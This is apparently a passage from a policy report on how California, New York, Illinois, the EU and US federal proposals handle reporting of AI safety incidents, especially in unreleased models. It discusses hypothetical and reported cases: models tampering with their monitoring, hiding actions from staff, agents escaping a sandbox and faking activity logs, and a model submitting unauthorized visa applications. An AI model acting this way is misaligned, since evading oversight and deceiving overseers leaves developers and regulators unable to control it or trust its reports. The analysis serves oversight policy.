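The frameworks can still be informative. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish one, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says its framework covers sabotage by AI and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons, so it addresses the kind of behavior in Cases B and C.

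SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it should cover the confidential summaries. It exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

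### New York's version

New York will require the same kinds of documents, with a few stricter terms. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. A company can replace the three-month schedule only if DIGIT, the state's new AI office, agrees. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

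A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with DIGIT before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. Kwon and Casper note that the state learns from this which companies to watch, but not which internal models they have. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could ask for a list of models, though a company might object that this goes beyond a registration form.

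### What the AI Office receives before and after release

The documents developers submit to the EU are more detailed than the state summaries, but the most detailed one is due only at release. The AI Act contains the notification duty, while the other deadlines come from the Code of Practice and apply only to signatories.

| Document | Deadline | What it can reveal about an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
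| Threshold notification | Within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of the company learning that it will | That the model exists or is planned |
| Safety framework | Complete within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release; sent within five business days of completion | How the company tests its models, and when it expects more dangerous ones |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | Test results, safeguards, past internal use and plans for later models |
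| Updated model report | Within five business days of completing the update; at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions | New evidence, including near misses |

The notification can reach the Commission before training starts. An early draft of the Code would have fixed the date at two weeks before training, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The notification contains little about how the model behaves, but California has no equivalent. Cal OES may not know that a new model exists until a company mentions it in a summary or releases it.

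The framework mostly describes procedures at a high level. Its most useful part for a regulator may be a forecast. Signatories that sort a risk into tiers must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. The AI Office could learn, for example, that within a year a company expects to have a model that gives much more help with biological weapons than its current ones.

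In the model report, the company must justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and describe how it has used the model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Samwald and colleagues also included a requirement that the report cover the company's development plans for the next six months and how the capabilities and tendencies of more advanced models may differ. A report on a released model may therefore be the AI Office's best source of information about its unreleased successor.

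Developers don't file a separate report for a model that never reaches the market. Kwon and Casper write that European regulators see mainly the high-level framework and any serious incidents for such models. The AI Office can request more detailed records, including evaluation results, but it has to know what to ask for. The threshold notification can help the office do that only if the company filed one, and the Commission wrote its notification instructions for companies that planned to market their models.

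### When would Cases B, C and E surface?

Suppose all three events happen on July 2 at a company that sends its California summaries at the end of each quarter, has signed the Code, and releases the model on November 20. If an event were a reportable incident, the company would have to report it to Cal OES by July 17. The table shows when each event might appear in the routine documents.

| Case | California | EU |
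|---|---|---|
| B: model in training tampers with its monitoring | September 30, if the company counts it as evidence about internal use | November 20, or earlier through an update on a released model |
| C: model in internal use hides its actions from staff | Probably September 30 | November 20, or earlier through an update on a released model |
| E: test finds major help with biological weapons | September 30, if the company has assessed misuse by its own staff; otherwise at release | November 20, perhaps with an earlier hint in a forecast |

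The delay is 90 days in California and 141 days in the EU. The September date assumes that the company finishes its assessment in time, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the assessment.

Case C fits the California summary best, because the framework must address models that get around oversight. The bigger problem is that a company might truthfully write only that its monitoring had found "isolated unexpected behavior", which would give Cal OES almost no information. By contrast, Delaney and colleagues' guide recommends that companies report any concerning autonomous behavior during internal use, such as attempts at unauthorized actions, and deliberately set a low threshold for including it. It also recommends a full update within 14 days if a serious, unforeseen event undermines the company's earlier argument that the model is safe. That would be faster than California's deadline for actual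 incidents, but the guide is voluntary.

Regulators might never hear about Case B. If the company abandons the model after the tampering and never uses or sells it, there may be neither an internal-use assessment nor a model report. However, the Code requires a signatory to update its report on a released model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for that model's safety has been materially undermined, and the Code's examples include near misses involving "a similar model". Tampering by a model closely related to a commercial one could qualify. The company would have to judge whether the models are similar enough and whether the episode was a near miss, and the update is due only within a "reasonable amount of time".

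The finding in Case E concerns catastrophic risk, because the definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. But it is an internal-use risk only if someone inside the company could exploit it. Delaney and colleagues take that threat seriously, partly because employees may have access to versions without safety filters. They recommend that companies compare the help an internal model gives with the help already available from public models. A company that doesn't consider the threat from insiders could leave the finding out of its summary.

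If the company releases the model, California requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, so the finding should become public by November 20. But the company might decide not to release the model if the result is alarming enough. The publication duty would then never apply, and California would have to rely on the confidential summary to learn of the most dangerous finding of the three.

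### Can a company learn less in order to report less?

The main objection to relying on the summaries is that a company required to summarize "any assessment" has nothing to summarize if it makes none. A careless company could therefore have less to report than a thorough one, as it could when incident deadlines start at discovery.

The published frameworks limit the problem. A company has to describe how it assesses internal-use risk, which would be hard to do credibly without making any assessments. It then has to follow the process it described. It can weaken the framework later, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics can challenge the change. The ban on misleading statements also discourages a company from describing the risk as low after a test suggests otherwise.

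Employees make these rules easier to enforce. According to Kodama and Chen, California protects all employees based in the state from retaliation if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken SB 53 and report it to the government. They give misleading statements and breaches of a published safety policy as examples of violations. An engineer who knows that a summary omitted a failed test could tell the attorney general.

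This reply is convincing for companies that hide what they know, but less so for companies that avoid tests that might reveal problems. If a framework promises only "appropriate" testing, a company can run a few easy tests and report the results in good faith. A $1 million fine is also modest, at about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and far less for the largest developers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments but still argues that transparency alone is insufficient.

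An honest assessment can also be wrong. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have included these in a summary before Rein found them, so Cal OES could not have learned of them by reading one. Kwon and Casper note that neither state law provides a way to verify a summary independently.

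The Code makes it harder for companies to avoid learning about their own models. Signatories must run at least light tests throughout a model's lifecycle and a full risk assessment before release. They generally need outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. But they choose when to run the light tests, so a company that schedules few during training will have less to explain at launch.

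### What the public knows about the summaries

A large developer on California's default schedule would have owed about three summaries by early December 2026. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page explains how to submit them but doesn't show which companies have done so or whether any have chosen a longer schedule.

California's first annual report, due from January 2027, may not cover the summaries that developers send to Cal OES, because the law requires it to cover critical safety incidents and doesn't mention the summaries. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, can include anything DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. For now, the best public guide to what a good summary might contain is the risk reports that companies such as Anthropic publish voluntarily, though these don't show what the companies told Cal OES.

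## Who receives the reports, and what can they do with them?

California's incident reports go to an emergency agency, Cal OES, which must review them but has no express power to ask follow-up questions. New York's will go to DIGIT, a new office inside the state's financial regulator, and Illinois's will go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. In the EU, the AI Office receives the reports and can also demand documents, test the model and require changes. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests, and EU officials must protect trade secrets in the reports they receive.

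### Filing a report in California

Suppose Case D happens on March 1, 2027. A model under test disrupts a hospital, a patient is injured, and the developer finds out the same day. The developer must report to Cal OES within 15 days, by March 16. The reporting section of SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires only the four items on the state's form: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

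A company could complete the form in a few sentences. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen earlier warnings. None of the form's four items requires a company to answer those questions.

The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. In the Hugging Face case, a report filed by August 4 could have left out the faked activity logs, which became public later that month and are the best evidence that the law applied.

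If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to disclose it to "an authority" suited to the incident, such as the police. In Case D, that duty would apply if the hospital's systems were still down and patients were in danger. The authority need not be Cal OES, and the law does not make clear whether this disclosure replaces the 15-day report. It probably doesn't, because the 15-day duty covers "any" critical safety incident and serves a different purpose. Because the 24-hour rule includes the phrase "as required by law", a company could argue that it must disclose only when some other law requires it, but that reading would leave the rule with almost no effect.

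Members of the public can report incidents through the same Cal OES portal, which belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. This could be useful for incidents that outside researchers discover, such as the takeover of the German wiki. But Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports, and can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Where the report can go next

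Cal OES or the attorney general may send an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that the Legislature and the governor may receive redacted versions. These recipients do not include foreign governments, other AI developers or the victim. In Case D, the reporting section does not entitle the hospital to a copy.

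California is stricter about the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send every three months. Cal OES must limit access to people with "a specific need to know", and the law does not list the summaries among the documents it may pass on. For example, a company might report in a summary that an in-house model has repeatedly hidden its actions from staff, as in Case C, but conclude that the episodes were not critical safety incidents. Cal OES would then have no express authority to share that summary with a federal agency or the governor.

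The omission also affects enforcement, because the attorney general enforces the duty to submit summaries but the law does not expressly let Cal OES forward them to the attorney general. The attorney general could probably get a summary from the company during an investigation, but would need a reason to start one. Arnold and Llerena find limits like these confusing because internal-use assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security, and states often lack the expertise to act on that information.

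California could also stop receiving some incident reports. Cal OES may allow developers to comply with a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict as California's. The federal rule would not have to require developers to send the state anything. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send DIGIT a copy of the federal report when they file it.

### Investigations by the attorney general

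According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, the idea behind SB 53 is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Cal OES can read a report and compare it with others, but the reporting section gives it no power to demand logs, interview engineers or inspect a model.

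The attorney general has more power, most of it from laws other than SB 53. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about its models' security and risks. The office sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and asks for $2,500 per violation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to report an incident, but the attorney general would first have to show that the incident met the law's narrow definition.

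According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure depends on what the company and the office count as losing control. But the state's lawyers got the figure by investigating, and there is no public sign that Cal OES had received it through the portal.

The investigation also shows the limits of a subpoena. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and sent mostly public material, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the office. No court has ruled on the dispute.

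The independent report had limits too. Mission Local reported that OpenAI restricted the outside investigators to 18 days of events, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator with the power to compel answers would not have to accept these limits.

Attorneys general can seek information even in states without an AI incident law. In August, fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). At least 12 of them must be from states other than California, New York and Illinois.

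SB 53's reporting section does not let Cal OES order a company to shut down a model. The November recommendations from the Governor of California would let the state do so in an emergency, but they are not law.

### New York's office and Illinois's two recipients

If the developer in Case D also has to report to New York, it has 72 hours to do so. The deadline is March 4 if the developer already has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The report contains the same four items as in California, and the same 24-hour rule applies. DIGIT's parent department already receives cyberattack reports from banks and insurers.

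DIGIT can share more than Cal OES can. Under New York's act, DIGIT may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. It must consider sending them to the attorney general, and it may weigh trade secrets and security risks but doesn't have to. The act doesn't define "governmental entities", so DIGIT could argue that the term includes a foreign regulator or the UK's AI Security Institute.

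The act does not expressly let DIGIT demand more facts about a particular incident. Each large developer must name a contact to receive DIGIT's questions, but that provision does not require the developer to answer them. DIGIT could try to fix this with a rule requiring developers to provide more information after an incident.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can impose penalties only for problems with a developer's registration or fees, including $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in it. The act creates no private right of action, as the insurance publisher IRMI explains, so the patient in Case D couldn't sue the developer for failing to report. The act doesn't affect any claim the patient has under ordinary injury law.

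The exemption from public-records law appears to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use risk reports made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are open to the public. A court would probably reject this argument, because the act also requires a confidential channel for submitting them.

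Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline. Developers there must report to both the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The attorney general therefore doesn't have to wait for another agency to forward the report. Internal-use summaries go to the emergency agency.

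LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists annual audits by independent third parties among the Illinois law's requirements, a check that California and New York lack. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer must send a redacted audit report to both Illinois recipients and publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. An auditor might find an incident that a company should have reported, though possibly months after it happened.

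### The AI Office's powers

In the EU, the developer in Case D would report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. If it had signed the Code of Practice, and the disruption counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the report would be due by March 6. The AI Office is not a separate agency. Under the European Union's AI Act, any reference to the office means the European Commission, so the body that reads the report can also use the Commission's powers over general-purpose models:

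- **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its safety documentation and any other information needed to check compliance.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, and ask for access to the model and its source code. It can do this if the documents were not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.
- **Measures.** Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

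A company that gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores a required measure can be fined even if it reported the incident on time. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the cap would be $600 million, compared with a cap of $1 million per violation in California.

These powers are less useful for unreleased models. They apply to providers, and a company with no model on the EU market may not count as a provider. Withdrawal and recall also have no effect on a model that only employees can use. The Commission would instead have to require the company to reduce the risk, for example by restricting what the model can access inside the company. But the AI Office has begun to use the first power, in its formal request to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach.

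Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, but lets them share it with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States should use this provision because the AI Office may soon have information relevant to American public safety. With such an agreement in place, the US government could learn about an incident in California from the EU.

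### What each recipient can do

| Question | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it demand more facts? | Cal OES has no express power; the attorney general can use subpoenas | DIGIT has no express power but might create a duty by rule | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Can it investigate? | Cal OES reviews reports; the attorney general investigates | DIGIT reviews reports; the attorney general enforces the act | Yes, including by testing the model |
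| Can it warn other developers? | Probably, if it doesn't pass on the report itself | Probably, on the same condition | Yes, if it protects confidential information |
| Can it tell the public? | Anonymized annual report from January 2027 | Anonymized annual report from January 2028, plus other safety information | Possibly, but the act requires no annual summary of these incidents |

It is least certain whether Cal OES can warn AI companies about problems revealed in incident reports. SB 53 does not include AI companies among those who may receive a report, but Cal OES could describe a software flaw without sharing the report that revealed it. A separate California statute, also on Counsel Stack, supports this reading because it makes the Cybersecurity Integration Center responsible for warning government agencies and partners outside government about cyberattacks. A warning about a flaw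 in widely used software fits that role. It is less clear that a warning about a model's tendency to falsify logs would fit, because that tendency is not a cyberattack.

Developers can also warn one another privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share certain information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists three subjects the agreement covers: flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, unauthorized access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

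The agreement could therefore cover the stolen weights in Case A and the biological-weapons finding in Case E, neither of which requires an incident report in California or New York. A company's competitors might learn of both events without the state being told. But that depends on how the companies use the agreement, and the Future of Life Institute found the details unclear.

### Staff and filings so far

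As of early December 2026, Cal OES had not announced how many incident reports it had received. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as quoted by Mission Local. Even a total of zero would not prove that companies were breaking the law, because the definition of an incident is so narrow that there may have been nothing they had to report.

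New York and Illinois have no filings under their laws yet because neither law is in force. In the EU, two notices from OpenAI are publicly known, about the German wiki and the Hugging Face breach. There may be others that aren't public.

There is even less information about who reads the reports. Michael Chen, who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Cal OES, which suggests that the agency is hiring people who know the subject, though it doesn't show how many. In New York, large developers must cover DIGIT's costs in proportional shares, so the office's budget should depend less on the state's finances. This funding doesn't guarantee that DIGIT can hire engineers who could earn far more at the companies they would supervise.

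Cal OES will have to sort the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One expert could read a handful of reports a year, but if California broadened the definition of a reportable incident, Cal OES would need a way to tell a serious loss of control from a faulty script.

### The case for secrecy, and its cost

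An incident report may describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed. RubyGems took more than two months to repair the flaw that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit, and an early public report could have alerted other attackers to it. Reports can also reveal how a company trains its models or guards their weights, which would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services.

Confidentiality may also produce better reports. A company that expects its report to appear in the news has reason to write as little as possible and to read the definition narrowly. This matters most for the deception category, where a company can nearly always find an argument against reporting. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules partly for this reason. They also point out that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that disclose incidents face more scrutiny than those that don't.

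But Arnold and Llerena also describe what people learned from the Hugging Face breach because it was public. Academics, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors examined the published facts and asked many of the most useful questions. If OpenAI had only sent California a confidential report, few officials would have seen it, and no outsider could have questioned the state's view that the breach did not meet the threshold.

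Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the law works. Voters can't tell whether companies had no incidents in a given year or failed to report them, and researchers can't compare what a company told the state with what it told its customers.

Much of this problem is avoidable, because Cal OES can disclose that a report exists while keeping its contents secret. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the anonymity of those who report and the action that follows a report as separate design choices. Every few months, Cal OES could publish the number of reports it had received in each category and the number that involved internal use. The exemption from the public-records law lets Cal OES refuse requests for the reports, but it doesn't forbid the agency to publish totals.

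For now, California requires only the annual report, which goes to the Legislature and the governor. It must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity is difficult with so few developers. If the report mentioned a model disrupting a hospital, most readers could work out which company was responsible, so Cal OES might remove the details that made the incident worth studying.

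Even if the first report gives only a total, a total of zero for 2026 would show that Cal OES reviewed no critical safety incident report from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. If the total is one or more, the public still won't know whether that breach was among the incidents reviewed.

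## Does any US federal rule cover internal incidents?

No US federal law clearly requires an AI company to report that a model has escaped its controls, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (November 30, 2026). The federal government has issued voluntary guidance, and a White House task force has demanded immediate disclosure, but neither creates a clear legal duty. Two bills introduced in Congress would require reports of some internal events even if nobody was hurt. One, the FRONTIER Act, would also override the state reporting laws.

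### General laws that might apply

Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) lists several federal laws that were not written for AI but could cover some incidents. The most relevant is a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors.

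This rule could cover Case A, because the theft of an unfinished model might well matter to investors. A public company might therefore have to announce the theft even though no state's AI law requires a report. But a privately held developer has no such duty, and a public company's four days start only when it decides the theft is material. The rule is much less likely to cover Cases B and C, because a model that misbehaves in-house may have little effect on the company's finances.

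Other laws require companies to notify people whose personal information has been exposed. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, such as by concealing known weaknesses, but this authority doesn't create a general duty to report those weaknesses. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behavior it finds in testing.

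### The October 2026 practices

On October 16, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives guidance on incidents during training and testing. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) notes that the guidance focuses particularly on pre-deployment models and models with reduced safeguards.

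The guidance defines two kinds of event:

- **Control incident:** one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight.
- **Near miss:** an event does not become a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, and "may or may not affect an external party". The definition avoids most of the problems with the state and EU definitions because it applies even if the company hasn't released the model, nobody was injured and the model didn't deceive anyone.

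"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and a model obeys them, the model's behavior is not the primary cause of a control incident under the guidance. The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or information is the target. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment may cause a control incident without hacking anything. If a human steals a model's weights, that is only a cybersecurity incident.

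The vaguest word in the definition is "significant". The guidance calls for companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leaves a common scoring system to future work. Companies might therefore disagree about whether it is significant if a model hides a skipped software test.

The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. It also asks developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. Such a channel could have helped in the RubyGems case if the registry had suspected an AI agent, although its staff would still have had to guess which company to contact.

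All ten practices are voluntary. Companies also have a reason to be cautious about following the reporting practices. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing among the areas that need more work.

### The White House demand

The administration had said it preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). On September 29, President Trump signed an accord with industry leaders on controls and audits, then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials.

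In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted real visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

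The demand does not appear to create a legal duty. A task force's announcement can't create one without a statute or a regulation based on a statute, and no federal statute clearly requires these reports. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reported that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. Trump has called the industry accord "morally binding", and the demand may be at most morally binding too. Companies could still comply, since the government also buys AI products and tests new models.

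The task force put Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process. The process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. Its scope is broader than the October definition of a control incident, which leaves out most jailbreaks because in those cases a person directs the model to misbehave.

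At the Trump AI task force's November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). It isn't clear whether those standards would be binding. The task force has a 120-day window, ending February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI.

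The task force also discussed how critical infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. In Case D, such protection might help the hospital but not the AI developer, which has more to fear from a candid report.

### Three proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, which covered incident reporting among many other AI issues. Later that month, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate bill that covered only incident reporting. He thought a narrower bill might win bipartisan support and move faster, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

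In July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. Under all three proposals, companies would report to the US Department of Commerce.

| | Great American AI Act | AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Critical AI safety incidents | Attempts to evade oversight or safeguards; unauthorized access to weights; potential weapons, cyber or other public-safety threats | Unauthorized access to weights; deception of the developer to subvert controls; loss of control; a fourth category that requires harm |
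| Deadline | 15 days | 7 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Status | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Introduced June 25, 2026; not enacted | Introduced July 23, 2026; not enacted |

The FRONTIER Act resembles California's law but omits most of its injury conditions. It has the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations and excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. Developers would have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. A model's escape from its test environment would arguably count as a loss of control, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours. A clearer definition of "loss of control" would remove the doubt.

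Moran's bill covers attempts as well as successes, so a model's failed attempt to disable its monitoring could still trigger a report. According to InternetUA's summary (2026), the bill also covers resistance to shutdown and potentially dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers and could impose fines of up to $2 million. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours.

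The table applies the October guidance and the two introduced bills to the five test cases, assuming that each covers the model.

| Case | October guidance (voluntary) | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weights of an unfinished model copied, nobody hurt | Not a control incident if a human did it | Reportable | Reportable |
| B: model in training tampers with its monitoring | Control incident if significant | Reportable | Reportable if it used deception or escaped control |
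| C: model in internal use hides its actions from staff | Control incident if significant | Probably reportable | Probably reportable if it subverted controls |
| D: model under test disrupts a hospital, patient injured | Probably a control incident | Probably reportable | Reportable if control was lost |
| E: test finds major help with biological weapons | Not a control incident | Possibly reportable | Probably not reportable |

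The bills differ mainly on Case E. The FRONTIER Act is about things that go wrong, and in Case E the test worked as intended. Moran's bill includes incidents involving potential biological threats, so it could cover the finding if a test result counts as an "incident."

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, at first for up to 45 days, if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law provides that power. But the bill requires little in an incident report beyond the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It also gives the department no power to demand documents, so the secretary could order a company to stop using an in-house model but could not compel it to explain the incident that prompted the order.

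Neither bill had become law by the end of November. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again. Democrats are planning many AI bills of their own for when they take control of Congress.

### Would preemption help or hurt?

The Great American AI Act would have broadly barred states from regulating AI development. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would preempt (override) state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would preempt.

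As written, the exchange seems to improve coverage of internal incidents. A developer whose model weights were stolen would have to tell the federal government within 72 hours, whereas today it doesn't have to file an incident report with any of the three states. The states' own reporting requirements would end, including the one that applies in Case D, but the federal definition would probably cover that case too. California's requirement for summaries of internal-use risk might also end, since it is arguably a transparency requirement. States could still enforce their general laws, such as the ban on unfair business practices that California has used to sue OpenAI.

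The larger risk is that federal law could preempt the three state laws before the federal system works. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this in examining OpenAI's proposal that Congress write the states' approach into federal law and then preempt their laws. Khan reasons that preemption is quick to enact, while the institutions and methods behind the new duties could take years to build. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

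The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem. It would rely on a new office in the Commerce Department but doesn't fund that office. It also doesn't specify whether preemption would survive if a court struck down the federal duties, so companies might not have to report to either the states or the federal government.

OpenAI's proposal could also leave some internal incidents uncovered. If Congress copied the states' definition of a critical safety incident, the theft in Case A would still not be reportable anywhere in the country. The scope of the federal definition therefore matters more than whether companies report to California or the federal government. A federal duty that didn't preempt state law would avoid the risk of a gap, but companies would have to follow two sets of rules.

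### California's option to accept a federal standard

SB 53 lets AI developers follow a designated federal reporting rule instead of the state's, which would avoid duplicate reports without preempting state law. Cal OES can designate a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

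A developer that wants to follow the federal standard instead of California's reporting rule declares this to Cal OES. It then complies with California's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to do so. Because the reports need not go to California, the state could learn of fewer incidents even if companies reported more.

Cal OES could in principle designate the October practices, because guidance documents are eligible. The practices are voluntary under federal law, but designation would make them binding under California law on any developer that chose them. However, they probably do not qualify, because although they cover Cases B and C better than SB 53 does, their definition of a control incident leaves out a human's theft of model weights that leads to an injury, which SB 53 includes. Companies would also have little reason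 to choose a standard that required more reports, unless they were already following it for the federal government.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would be a stronger candidate for Cal OES approval if Congress passed it without preemption. California would keep some control, because Cal OES must withdraw its approval if the federal standard no longer meets the two conditions. If Congress preempted SB 53 and later weakened the federal duty, California could not restore its own reporting rule unless Congress also lifted the preemption.

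## How could a reporting duty cover internal incidents that cause no harm?

A law could cover most harmless internal incidents by requiring companies to report certain events, such as a theft of model weights or a disabled monitor, whether or not they cause harm. Reformers in California and Europe have proposed such changes, along with duties to look for incidents and powers to investigate them. The difficulty is that models do many odd things in training, and few of them are worth a regulator's time.

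### What California's government has recommended

Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, about two months after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to assess several possible changes to the state's AI laws. One would redefine a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. The others would place independent inspectors inside the companies, have outsiders verify the companies' safety documents, and require a "kill switch" for frontier models.

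If the Legislature followed that wording literally, it might still leave out the theft in Case A. A developer whose model weights are copied by a human thief has lost a secret but arguably still controls the model. But the order set only a minimum, so the agency was free to recommend more.

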